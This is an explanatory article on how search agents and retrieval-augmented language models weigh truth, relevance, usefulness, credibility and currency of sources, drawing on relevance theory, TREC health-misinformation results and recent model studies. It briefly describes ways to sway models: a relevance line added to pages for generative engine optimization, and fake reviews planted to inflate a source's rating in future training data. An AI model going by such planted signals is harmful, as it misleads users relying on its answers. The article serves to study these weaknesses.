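# Truth and usefulness in retrieved information: how well AI systems judge sources, dates, commercial interest and evidence quality

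## What is the difference between a true document and a useful one?

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results, and writes an answer or makes a choice from them. People use search agents to compare products, look up symptoms, follow the news and collect evidence for research. In a related technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program adds retrieved documents to the model's input before the model answers. In both cases, the answer depends on the documents and on how well the model judges them.

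A document can match a question closely and still be wrong. It can also be correct but out of date, or correct and current but no help to the person who asked. Information scientists have argued over these differences for more than sixty years, mostly under the name of relevance. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, dates the explicit debate to a 1958 conference where Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from relevance to a user.

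### How a search agent works

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a new migraine drug is worth trying. The agent writes a search query, such as the drug's name plus "migraine trial results". A search engine compares the query with its index of web pages and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a line or two of text about the page). The agent opens and reads a few of them, and may search again with different words if the first pages were poor. Then it writes the answer, usually with links to some of the pages it read.

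The agent starts judging documents when it words the query, before it has seen any. A query about a drug's benefits will bring up different pages from one about its side effects. The query may also miss what the user needs. Mizzaro's *How many relevances in information retrieval* distinguishes the user's real need, the need as the user perceives it, the request in ordinary language, and the query. In the paper's example, a professor tells a student to write about practical applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student has only a confused idea of filtering and looks for applications to information retrieval instead. An intermediary then searches the database for "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". Documents that fit this query perfectly may be no help with the student's assignment.

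The search engine decides the order of the results, so an agent that opens three out of ten will mostly see what the engine ranked highest. Publishers know this, and some now write web content so that AI systems will cite or recommend it, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO).

The agent chooses which results to open based on little more than their titles, addresses and snippets. Information scientists call this kind of stand-in a surrogate, and Mizzaro describes several experiments from the 1960s on how well people can judge a document from one. In 1961, Rath, Resnick and Savage found no significant difference between judgements from titles, abstracts or keywords and judgements from the whole document, but in 1969 Tefko Saracevic found significant differences when he compared titles and abstracts with full texts. None of the experiments found that a longer surrogate made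 judgements worse.

Once a page is open, the agent has to decide how much of it to believe. Pages often disagree with one another or with what the model learned in training, and researchers call either kind of disagreement a knowledge conflict. Agreement between sources is independent corroboration only if they did not copy one another or share an origin, so five news sites that all copied a claim from one press release count as one source. The agent then decides which claims to include in the answer and how firmly to state them, and the user may never learn which pages it passed over.

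### Truth, relevance, utility, credibility, authority and currency

We can define the main terms with an invented press release. It is ten years old, and in it a drug maker announces the results of a trial of its new migraine drug. The company reports that, among 400 patients, those who took the drug had two fewer attacks a month than those who took a placebo. It also calls the drug a turning point in migraine care.

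A claim is true if it describes things as they are. Most documents contain many claims, so a document can be true in one place and false in another. It may report a trial's figures exactly but wrongly call the trial a turning point. Readers can't tell from the text alone which claims are true. White's *Patrick Wilson* (2019) surveys the work of a Berkeley philosopher and librarian who spent much of his career on this problem. Wilson held that true statements carry no mark that identifies them as true, so everyone has to make do with the best-attested opinion available.

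Topical relevance is how closely a document's subject matches the question. The press release is highly relevant in this sense to almost any question about the drug and migraine. Utility is how much a document improves what a particular user can decide or do, so the release's utility varies from user to user. A document can even have utility without topical relevance. Wilson gave the example of a person studying how young children form concepts, who might get no help from writings on that subject but a great deal from writings about chimpanzees.

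Credibility is how far a source deserves belief, judging from who it is and how it works. A drug maker knows its own trial data better than any outsider, but it profits from favorable results. Wilson listed several reasons people believe a source, including its occupation, its reputation, the plausibility of the claim and a record of success at related tasks. White thinks the record of success is probably the best test.

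Authority is a source's standing or prominence, which search engines often measure by links or popularity. Wilson's own term "cognitive authority" means influence that a person would accept as proper, which is nearer to credibility. Wilson refused to treat standing as a judgement of quality. If a reader wants the best books on Cretan history, someone who lists the books that experts regard most highly is only reporting the experts' opinions, not evaluating the books. White finds this too strict for practical purposes, since good personal advice is scarce and counts of scholarly citations can stand in for it. Two works that Wilson had praised decades earlier, Nehru's book on India and a paper on misleading metaphors, had about 3,000 and 4,000 citations by the time White checked. The crowd agreed with the expert in these two cases, which shows that standing can track quality but not how often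 it does.

A document is current if it still holds at the date the question is about, whatever its age. Suppose regulators added a heart warning to the drug six years after the trial. The press release is then out of date for a question about the drug's safety today, but current for a question about what the firm announced at launch.

### Cooper, Wilson and Saracevic

In 1971 William Cooper, a colleague of Wilson's at Berkeley, proposed a definition of relevance based on entailment, a concept from mathematical logic. A set of sentences entails an answer if the answer must be true whenever all the sentences are true. Cooper called a sentence logically relevant to a yes-or-no question if it belongs to some set that entails "yes" or "no" but would not entail that answer without it. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

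Suppose the question is whether Ana may take the migraine drug, and the collection holds three sentences:

- No one with heart disease may take the drug.
- Ana has heart disease.
- The drug comes in blue tablets.

The first two sentences together entail "no". Without either one, the conclusion doesn't follow, so both are relevant. The sentence about blue tablets is about the drug but doesn't help answer the question. "Ana has heart disease" doesn't mention the drug, so a search by subject could easily miss it.

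Cooper's definition doesn't require the sentences to be true. If Ana's heart is healthy, the sentence about her heart disease is false but still logically relevant, and anyone who relies on it will reach the wrong answer. The definition also doesn't take the user into account. The same sentence is relevant even if Ana has known about her heart disease for years and learns nothing from it.

Two years later Cooper separated utility from logical relevance and argued that evaluators of retrieval systems should measure utility. According to Mizzaro, Cooper thought that utility depends on many things besides topic, including accuracy, credibility, source of publication, recency and authorship. Cooper argued that a near-ideal measure would be the value users place on what a system gives them, if anyone could quantify it properly. Cooper outlined a way to get these values from users, acknowledged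 that it was impractical, and then described compromises.

Evaluators usually pay assessors to grade documents in the user's place, or lately they use an LLM judge, a language model that grades documents or answers. Most of this grading is about topic, though assessors of health searches at TREC, a yearly American evaluation of search systems, have also marked whether pages were correct. These grades often differ from the user's own. In 1968 Lesk and Salton found 30% agreement between users' judgements of relevance and other people's, although comparisons between retrieval methods held up whichever judgements they used. This suggests that other people's judgements can show which of two search methods is better on average, but they are less reliable for a search agent that has to choose documents for one particular user.

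Wilson's objection to relying on users' own valuations was different. People can be satisfied with things that do not help them, as when a patient is delighted with a web page that is wrong. In his 1973 paper "Situational Relevance", Wilson therefore tied relevance to a person's concerns and beliefs by a logical connection that holds whether or not the person notices it. A concern here is any matter where the person cares which possibility is true.

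In an example White adapts from Wilson, a customer believes that a bank account holds at least $150, and would much prefer that it did. A statement confirming the balance is directly relevant to this belief. News that a cheque for $175 has bounced is indirectly relevant, because it makes the belief much less probable. The belief could still be true, since the cheque would also bounce if the account held $160. Cooper's test relied on strict entailment, so it could not count evidence of this kind as relevant, and Wilson used inductive logic to include it. The news remains relevant even if the customer ignores every alert from the bank.

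Wilson later applied the same thinking to decisions. He described needed information as "crucial information, lack of which would result in a worse decision". A person who would decide just as well without a piece of information does not need it, however interesting it is. Whether a user needs information is therefore a question of fact, and the user can be wrong about it.

Saracevic (2007), of Rutgers University, tried to fit all these notions into one general form, in which relevance is a relation between information and a context, such as a problem, a task or a state of knowledge. The relation is based on some property, such as topicality or utility, and it comes in degrees. So "this document is relevant" is incomplete until someone adds what it is relevant to and in which respect. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) had already distinguished the main kinds of relevance. System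 relevance is the match an algorithm computes between a query and a text. Topical relevance concerns the subject, and cognitive relevance concerns fit with what the user knows and needs to learn. Situational relevance concerns the task or problem at hand. Saracevic equated it with utility and gave usefulness in decision making as one of the tests for it.

Saracevic also roughly distinguished systems, which create relevance by following a matching procedure, from people, who derive it by relating a text to their own problem. Saracevic allowed for cases in between in the 2007 paper, and a search agent is one. The search engine supplies matches, and the agent then does part of the work of relating them to the user's problem, which users used to do themselves. Often its only evidence of that problem is a single typed request. The theory gives little guidance on how to do this well, and Saracevic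 acknowledged that moving from a general understanding of relevance to practical application is very difficult.

### Three readers of one press release

The usefulness of the press release in the migraine example depends largely on the user. Suppose every figure in it is correct and three people ask a search agent about the drug.

Suppose a patient wants to choose a treatment this month. The release gives some help by comparing the drug with a placebo, but it doesn't compare it with the other drugs the patient is considering. It also predates the heart warning. An agent that based its answer on the release could steer the patient to a worse choice without writing anything false. This patient needs the later trials and the drug's current label.

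A journalist who wants to check what the firm told the public at launch has no better source than the release, because it is the announcement itself. A recent medical review would serve the patient far better, but it would give the journalist only a second-hand account. If the trial figures turned out to be false, the release would still be useful to the journalist, and might be more useful, because it would prove that the firm had published them. An agent that always rejected old pages and company pages would discard the one page the journalist needs.

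A historian studying how drug companies wrote about their products would collect the phrase "turning point" from this press release, though a patient would do well to ignore it. What the firm left out may also matter to the historian. But the historian needs many such releases, and if the archive already holds fifty like this one, another adds little.

The text, publisher and topic are the same in all three cases. Even the firm's credibility depends on the question, since it has a stake in claims about how well the drug works but is the best possible source on what it announced. A single quality score for each web page, fixed in advance, would be wrong for at least one of these people.

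### What a source is worth to a decision

We can calculate utility for a simple decision. Suppose the patient is choosing between drugs A and B, one of which is better for this patient. Based on what the patient already knows, A is better with probability 0.6. Without more information, the patient should choose A and will be right 60% of the time.

Now the agent finds a page that compares the two drugs and concludes that one is better. Suppose this conclusion is right with probability 0.8, whichever drug is better. Following it raises the patient's chance of choosing correctly from 0.60 to 0.80. Decision theorists call this gain of 0.20 the value of the information.

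If the verdict is right with probability 0.55, the result is quite different, even though the page is still on topic and still right more often than wrong. A verdict for A only confirms the patient's existing choice, so the result depends on what the patient should do when the verdict is B.

| | Verdict right with probability 0.80 | Verdict right with probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is B and B is better | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
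| Verdict is B but A is better | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
| Chance that B is better, given a verdict for B | 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 | 0.22 / 0.49 ≈ 0.45 |
| Best choice after a verdict for B | B | A |
| Correct choices if the patient always follows the verdict | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Correct choices if the patient uses the verdict as well as possible | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the weaker page, A remains the better choice even if the verdict is for B. Since the patient should choose A either way, the page cannot improve the decision. Its value is zero, which in Wilson's terms means the patient did not need it.

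An agent that follows the weaker page anyway makes five more wrong choices in every hundred than one that never searched, as its rate of correct choices falls from 0.60 to 0.55. This overtrust can arise from source preference, a model's tendency to favour content because of the source it is attributed to, if a respected name leads the agent to treat a 0.55 page like a 0.80 one. An agent that distrusted the stronger page and ignored it would make twenty fewer correct choices in every hundred than one that followed it.

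If the favoured option has a prior probability p of being better and the page's verdict is right with probability q, a reader picks the better option with probability q by following the verdict and p by ignoring it. The page is useful only when q is greater than p, and the gain is then q − p. A patient who had no idea which drug was better (p = 0.5) would gain 0.05 from the same weak page that was worthless at p = 0.6. A specialist who was already 90% sure of A would gain nothing even from the stronger page.

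A page that always recommends A because its owner sells A is right 60% of the time in this example. It has no value either, because it would recommend A whichever drug was better. But a page known to be wrong four times in five is worth as much as the stronger page, because the patient can do the opposite of what it recommends.

The calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, and the result can change if they aren't. Suppose wrongly choosing A does one and a half times as much harm as wrongly choosing B. Always choosing A and always choosing B then have the same expected harm, 0.60 in units of the smaller mistake. Following the 0.55 page reduces it to 0.54, so the weak page is now useful to this patient.

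The calculation also assumes that the page's errors are independent of the evidence the patient already had. If the patient's 0.6 came from the same trial that the page relies on, the agent would be counting that trial twice. Independence also matters when an agent combines several weak pages. At a prior of 0.6, with both mistakes again equally bad, two independent 0.55 pages that favor B are not quite enough to justify switching, but three are. With three, the chance that B is better rises to about 0.55, and a patient who switches only when all three favor B will be right about 61% of the time. If the second and third pages copied the first, they add no evidence, and the patient should stay with A.

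## Does ranking by relevance find documents that are correct and useful?

Whether a page improves a decision depends on how likely it is to be right, as the calculation for the two migraine drugs showed. A search engine that ranks pages by how closely they match the query does not measure how likely they are to be right. A page that recommends toothpaste for pimples matches a question about toothpaste and pimples just as well as a page that warns against it. To find out how much this matters, researchers have had people grade the same pages separately for usefulness and correctness. More recently, they have given such pages to language models and checked the models' answers.

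### How TREC graded health pages

From 2019 to 2022 TREC ran a yearly competition on searches for health advice, called the Health Misinformation track after its first year. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes the third round. The organisers wrote 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" (the answer is no), and took the correct answer to each from a source they considered credible. Seven research groups then submitted 71 rankings, called runs, of pages drawn from more than a billion English web pages.

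Assessors graded the pages near the top of these rankings in three ways. For usefulness, they judged whether a searcher would find the page helpful in deciding about the treatment. TREC (2021) told them to ignore whether the page was wrong or even dangerous, because people who fall for misinformation do find it useful. TREC (2020) had similarly told assessors that a searcher who doesn't know the correct answer may consider an incorrect page useful. These grades measure how useful a page seems to the searcher, which Wilson would not have accepted as a test of whether the page helps.

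For supportiveness, the assessors recorded whether the page encouraged the treatment, discouraged it or did neither, without consulting the official answer. The organisers worked out afterwards which pages were correct. For credibility, the assessors rated the source on a three-point scale, using their own judgement. Government and hospital sites tended towards the top, and advertising, personal blogs and forum posts towards the bottom. Pages that contradicted well-known medical consensus also belonged at the bottom, so the credibility grades were not fully independent of correctness.

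The organisers combined the three grades into one order of preference, from 12 down to −3. Where the table gives two numbers, the higher one is for pages that address the question directly.

| | Excellent credibility | Good credibility | Low credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and correct | 12 or 11 | 10 or 9 | 8 or 7 |
| Useful but neutral | 6 or 5 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Not useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
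| Seems useful but incorrect | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A useless page ranks above every incorrect one because the searcher will ignore it. Credibility raises the rank of a correct page but lowers that of an incorrect one, so an incorrect page from an excellent source ranks last. This is presumably because readers are more likely to believe a wrong claim from a source they trust.

Each run received two scores. The helpful score measures how closely its ranking resembles an ideal one, which lists the pages with positive values in order of preference. The harmful score measures how closely it resembles a ranking of the incorrect pages with the worst first. The organisers advised against the usual single measure of ranking quality, which adds up credit for relevant pages, because it ignores incorrect information. The assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 questions and found no harmful pages for three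 of those, so the scores are based on 32 questions.

### What better matching did in 2021

The baseline run used BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. Other groups added a neural reranker, a language model that processes the query together with each of the top pages and reorders those pages. The table shows some of the results.

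| Ranking method | Knew the correct answer? | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword baseline | No | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25 with a medical neural reranker | No | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| BM25 on a collection filtered for credibility | No | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Separate models for usefulness, supportiveness and credibility | No | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| People searching for correct pages | Yes | 0.264 | 0.055 |
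| Reworded question, neural reranker and stance reranker | Yes | 0.297 | 0.038 |

The keyword ranking was slightly closer to the harmful ideal than to the helpful one. The medical reranker raised the helpful score by 60%, but it also raised the harmful score by 6%. It still had the best difference between the two scores of any automatic run, so better matching helped even though it didn't remove the wrong pages. Two other groups reduced the harmful score without knowing the answers. One searched only a collection meant to contain credible health pages, and the other estimated usefulness, supportiveness and credibility separately.

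The largest gains went to runs that started from the correct answer. A group at the University of Waterloo reworded each question by hand to agree with the correct answer, reranked the results, and then used a system called Vera to promote pages that supported that answer. Its two best runs scored about 0.298 and 0.040. They beat people who had searched for correct pages, although those people had not tried to put the most credible pages first, which the scoring rewards. Another of the group's runs used the correct answer but apparently not Vera, and it scored 0.267 and 0.093. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from rewording the question, which a search agent does every time it writes a query.

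An agent doesn't start with the correct answer, but it can try to predict it. In 2022, the track's last year, the organisers asked groups to predict yes or no for 50 new questions. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, reports that the leading run, gpt3b, got 86% right. The same group's best automatic ranking scored 0.350 helpful and 0.089 harmful, against 0.199 and 0.149 for its keyword run. These scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because the organisers had changed the questions and the preference order. The group also submitted runs with "neg" in their names, which seem to have used the opposite of the predicted answers. One of these scored 0.148 helpful and 0.287 harmful. If that reading is right, ranking pages by a predicted answer improves results when the prediction is correct but moves correct pages down the ranking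 when it is wrong.

### Language models on the same questions

The TREC runs predate ChatGPT, and researchers have since reused the questions to test newer systems. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) tested Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo on 150 of them. The engines answered 50–70% correctly, with no significant difference between them. Most failures were pages that gave no clear yes or no. Among pages that did answer, 80–90% were correct.

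They also simulated two kinds of searcher. One acts on the first answer it finds, after reading about two pages. The other reads until it has found three pages that contain an answer, usually after about five pages, and follows the majority. The second searcher did no better than the first and sometimes did worse. Pages that one engine ranks highly for the same query may share errors, which would make a majority among them weak evidence that the answer is correct.

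Seven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered the same questions without searching and were right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy varied with the prompt's wording and the question set, and GPT-4 got only 68% of the 2021 questions right even with the most reliable prompt. Giving the smaller models search results improved their accuracy by up to 30%.

These averages don't show what happens when the page a model reads is wrong. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They chose 27 general health questions from 2021 and 22 COVID-19 questions from 2020, all with both helpful and harmful pages in the TREC collections. They gave a model one page at a time, and an LLM judge checked whether the model's answer agreed with the official one. The table gives the percentage of answers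 that did.

| Model and questions | No page | One helpful page | One harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general health | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5, general health | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 |

GPT-4.1 could answer nearly nine in ten general health questions correctly without retrieved pages, but its accuracy fell by 51 percentage points when it was given one wrong page. Four other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, also followed pages they should have ignored, and their accuracy fell to between 34% and 38%.

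The harmful pages in this set had preference values of −2 or −3, which means that TREC's assessors had rated their credibility good or excellent. The helpful pages were also rated good or excellent, so a model could hardly have told the two groups apart by how respectable the source looked. It would have had to rely on its own knowledge or detect a flaw in the text.

The models did better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more carefully on this subject because it had attracted so much misinformation. But the 2020 pages also came only from news sites, and TREC graded them on a different scale, so the pages may account for some of the difference. The wording of the question also mattered. When given a harmful page about general health, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth, but only 32.6% if it leaned away from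 it.

Giving a model a single misleading page is a harder test than most searches, because an agent usually reads several pages. GPT-4.1 did better when it also saw a helpful page, whichever page came first. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the strongest public models of late 2026 may be better at resisting wrong pages.

### What sways a model when pages disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, looked for the features of a page that sway a model when it reads one page on each side of a question. They built a dataset called ConflictingQA, which pairs contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages on both sides.

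GPT-4 wrote the questions, on subjects from nuclear energy to sleep. GPT-3.5 turned each question into two opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and the researchers collected the top 20 Google results for each. Two other models labelled each page as answering yes or no, and the researchers kept only pages where the labels agreed. From each page they took the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) that best matched the question, and left out web addresses, dates and headings. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this produced 2,208 passages on 238 questions.

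In each trial, a model received one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, and had to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. The researchers ran each pair in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which passage comes first.

Win rate was strongly related to the similarity between the passage and the question in every model except GPT-4. Reading level and range of vocabulary had no relation to win rate in any model. To check whether similarity was the cause, Wan and colleagues had another model, Claude Instant, edit the passages that argued for yes. Some edits added signs of reliability that people look for, such as scientific references, more information or a more objective tone. Others made the passage more obviously relevant. The simplest put a line at the top saying the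 text was about the question, and another added a sentence stating the passage's position plainly. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

Compared with the control, the signs of reliability made no difference to the win rate or lowered it, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. The extra line at the top contains no evidence, so a sensible reader would give it no weight. Publishers can also add it easily, which makes it an obvious trick for generative engine optimization.

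The result for references is harder to interpret, because a passage doesn't become more accurate when a language model adds references to it. A model that ignored them wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The models also saw no web addresses or dates, so they had little chance to judge who had written a page or when. Later tests with named sources address this gap. Some of the conflicts had nothing to do with reliability. For example, two passages disagreed about whether coral snakes live in Africa because one described Old World species and the other American ones. The experiment is good evidence that relevance could sway models of 2023 more than it should, but weaker evidence that they couldn't recognize a reliable page.

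Wan and colleagues also had models rate how convincing single passages were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a developer who wants to know which pages will sway a model has to test it rather than rely on its ratings.

### Can a model pick out the useful passages?

One possible remedy is to ask the model to filter the search results before it answers, keeping useful passages and dropping those that are only on topic. *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this.

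In one experiment, GPT-3.5 received sets of ten passages. Each set contained at least one passage that held the correct answer, some false passages made to resemble it, and some that were on topic but didn't answer the question. One prompt asked for relevant passages and another for useful ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 37% of the passages GPT-3.5 picked as relevant held the correct answer, compared with 57% of those it picked as useful. It found about the same share of the correct passages with both prompts, 74% and 73% respectively. GPT-3.5 could therefore distinguish usefulness from relevance, and asking for useful passages left fewer wrong ones in its selection.

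On MS MARCO, a set of queries from Bing, the advantage disappeared. The share of right passages rose only from 33% to 37%, and GPT-3.5 now missed more of them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because of how they made the false passages. For Natural Questions, they swapped names and dates in true passages, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "the Housing Act Gibraltar" instead of "the Housing Act 1980". For MS MARCO, they had a language model write fluent false passages. The two sets also have different kinds of questions, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, GPT-3.5 was rejecting passages that read badly and would still have rated a well-written falsehood as useful, much as TREC's imagined searcher would.

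All five models in the study, which included small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, also changed their judgements noticeably when the right passage moved to a different place in the list. Shuffling the list several times and combining the results reduced this problem. The models gave better answers from the passages they judged useful than from the raw search results, but much worse answers than when they saw only the right passages.

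### Useful to the model or useful to the user

These experiments assume that a passage is either useful for a question or not, whichever model reads it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, dropped that assumption. They define the utility of a passage d to a model L on a question q as a difference in accuracy:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

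The first term is the model's accuracy when it reads the passage, and the second is its accuracy when it reads nothing. Each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), so on a single question a passage has positive utility only if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it. Even a perfect passage has no utility if the model already knows the answer or misunderstands the passage.

They applied this definition to Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, all small open models. On two of the three main question sets, only about half the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence were useful to a given model. Passages that were useful to one model were also often less useful to another. Qwen3-8B answered 74.6% of Natural Questions correctly when given the retrieved passages that were useful to it, 67.3% when given the annotators' passages, and 55.0% when given the passages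 that were useful to Llama.

Part of this gap follows from the definition, because Llama's collection has no passages for questions that Llama could already answer, even if Qwen needed help with them. The researchers also picked each model's own passages by checking which ones led it to the right answer, so 74.6% is an upper limit that no real system could count on reaching. But the models also seemed to differ in which text they could process easily. Among passages that humans had marked as evidence, the ones that helped a model had, on average, wording that the model could predict better.

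An agent would benefit from recognizing which passages it needs, but the four models Zhang and colleagues tested mostly couldn't. When asked to choose the useful passages from 20 search results, weaker models often did better with a stronger model's choices than with their own. On 2WikiQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama answered 36.4% correctly with its own selection and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's. The models seem to have judged what would be useful to any reader, rather than what information they lacked themselves.

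A developer can measure a page's utility to the model automatically, with a list of questions and correct answers, but a page can help the model without helping the user, or the reverse. Suppose someone asks an agent what the trial of the migraine drug found. If the model doesn't know, the old press release supplies the figures and scores 1, however little it helps a patient choose a treatment. The drug's current label, with its heart warning, would score 0 for a model that had learned the warning in training. The patient might still need the label more than any other page, to check the agent's claim or to show to a doctor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passages have uses beyond making answers correct, including supporting citations, but leave measuring them to future work.

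## Do models know which sources are reliable?

Unlike the models in Wan and colleagues' experiment, a search agent sees web addresses, usually before it opens a page. If it has learned in training that one site checks its facts and another invents them, it can use this to decide which pages to open and how much to believe them. The simplest way to test for this knowledge is to name a source and ask the model how credible it is. A model needs to be able to tell good sources from bad ones in order to favor the good ones, but it may still ignore its own ratings when documents disagree.

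### Rating a news site by its name

A later version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) audits nine models that were current in 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini from OpenAI, three sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta, and two Gemini models from Google. Each model received only a site's domain name and had to return a credibility score from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high), or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site, with a short explanation. All nine gave the news agency Reuters more than 0.9.

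The researchers compared these numbers with a list that Hause Lin and colleagues had made by merging six existing sets of ratings. The six sets included ratings from NewsGuard, which employs reviewers to grade news sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that does similar work. The list had 7,523 entries, not counting inactive sites.

Yang and Menczer measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average correlation was 0.50 with the human ratings and 0.79 with one another. GPT-3.5, an older model, also scored 0.50 against the human ratings, so newer and larger models had not come any closer to them.

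The models' agreement does not independently confirm their ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of news outlets in their training data, and the models probably share much of that data. If so, an agent that asked three models to vote on a source would learn little more than if it asked one. Someone could also try to improve an outlet's rating by publishing fake reviews of it for future models to learn from.

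Within each company's range, larger models more often returned −1, declining to rate a site, mostly for less popular sites. Smaller models rated more sites but made more mistakes. The researchers checked all nine models' responses for 200 sites and found two kinds of clear error. Some responses described the wrong organisation, and others rated a site the model had failed to identify. For example, five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials. A refusal is more useful to an agent than an invented rating, because the agent can look the source up. A site's popularity affected whether models rated it, but had no clear effect on how well their ratings matched the human ones.

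Most of the models also rated left-leaning sites more favorably than right-leaning ones, relative to human ratings. For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer had a measure of whether Democrats or Republicans in the United States shared them more on Twitter. They subtracted each site's human rating from the model's rating. The difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites in seven of the nine models. The exceptions were GPT-4 and o1-mini.

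A single sentence in the prompt could change this. When told to identify as Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. When told to identify as Independents, five had no significant lean and four leaned weakly left, and all nine came closer to the human ratings than they did by default. Yang and Menczer worry that an assistant tailored to a user's politics would rate sources to match those politics.

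### Rating the wider web

Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested models on 10,000 web domains, including news outlets, government offices, universities, shops and social media. They scored each domain's authority from 0 to 9 using PageRank, an early Google algorithm that gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. For a second dataset of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, they measured authority by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on each one.

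The five models were small and open: three sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Llama 3. Yao and colleagues asked them to rate domains one at a time (pointwise), two at a time (pairwise) or in a whole list (listwise). For pairs and lists, the model either scored each domain or put them in order, and scoring usually worked better. The table gives Spearman correlations between the models' scores and PageRank for lists of ten domains.

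| Model | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise | Listwise, with text from each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The method mattered greatly for the smallest Qwen model but hardly at all for the larger ones. Yao and colleagues recommend the listwise method because it does nearly as well as the pairwise one and needs only one pass through the model. These correlations are higher than Yang and Menczer's 0.50, but the tests differ. Each of Yao's lists contained one domain from every PageRank level, which makes the domains easier to rank than ten random websites.

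Qwen3-32B picked the domain with the higher PageRank 99% of the time when the two scores were at least five points apart, but only 37% of the time when they were no more than two points apart, which is worse than guessing. The model's choices on these close pairs seem to have differed systematically from the PageRank order, though they were not necessarily wrong.

### Why links are a poor stand-in for reliability

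Yao and colleagues base their idea of authority on Wilson's "cognitive authority", which is influence that people accept as proper. A link doesn't show that acceptance, because people link to pages that are famous, convenient or outrageous as well as to pages they trust. In the AuthorityBench data, social media domains, where anyone can post, had an average PageRank of 6.0, compared with 5.7 for government domains and 5.6 for education domains.

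PageRank also underrates official sites that few others link to. The site of the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, had a PageRank of 2. Qwen3-32B rated the site 9, which the benchmark counts as a large error, although the department is the definitive source on its own rules. Yao and colleagues point out this problem and add that PageRank is slow to recognize new sources and can rank a respected academic blog below a general news aggregator, even on the blog's own subject.

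The models also made mistakes. Qwen3-32B gave a score of 6 to Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum with a PageRank of 0, probably because the brand is well known. Recognising famous names helps a model on the test of players, films and songs. Qwen3-32B's correlation on that test reached 0.86 for players and 0.90 for films, but these results don't show that it can judge whether a source is reliable.

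Even so, the models' judgments of sources' authority helped them answer questions. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs and collected ten pages for each from Bing. A model scored the ten pages and then answered from the highest-scoring ones. When it scored them for authority, it had only their web addresses.

Without any filtering, the five models got 51–58% of the answers right, not much better than guessing. Qwen3-14B improved from 58% to 77% when it answered from the page whose address it rated most authoritative. It got 52% with the page it rated most relevant and 60% with the one it rated most useful. All five models did best with the authority filter, however many pages they kept. But the researchers had mixed pages with high and low PageRank and chosen subjects where obscure sites often mislead. The same filter could make answers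 worse on subjects where small specialist sites are more reliable than large general ones.

### Judging credibility from the text

In AuthorityBench, adding text from each site made listwise ratings worse for all five models (last column of the table). Yao and colleagues think the text drew attention to style and fluency, which have little to do with authority. Text did help with close pairs, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 73%.

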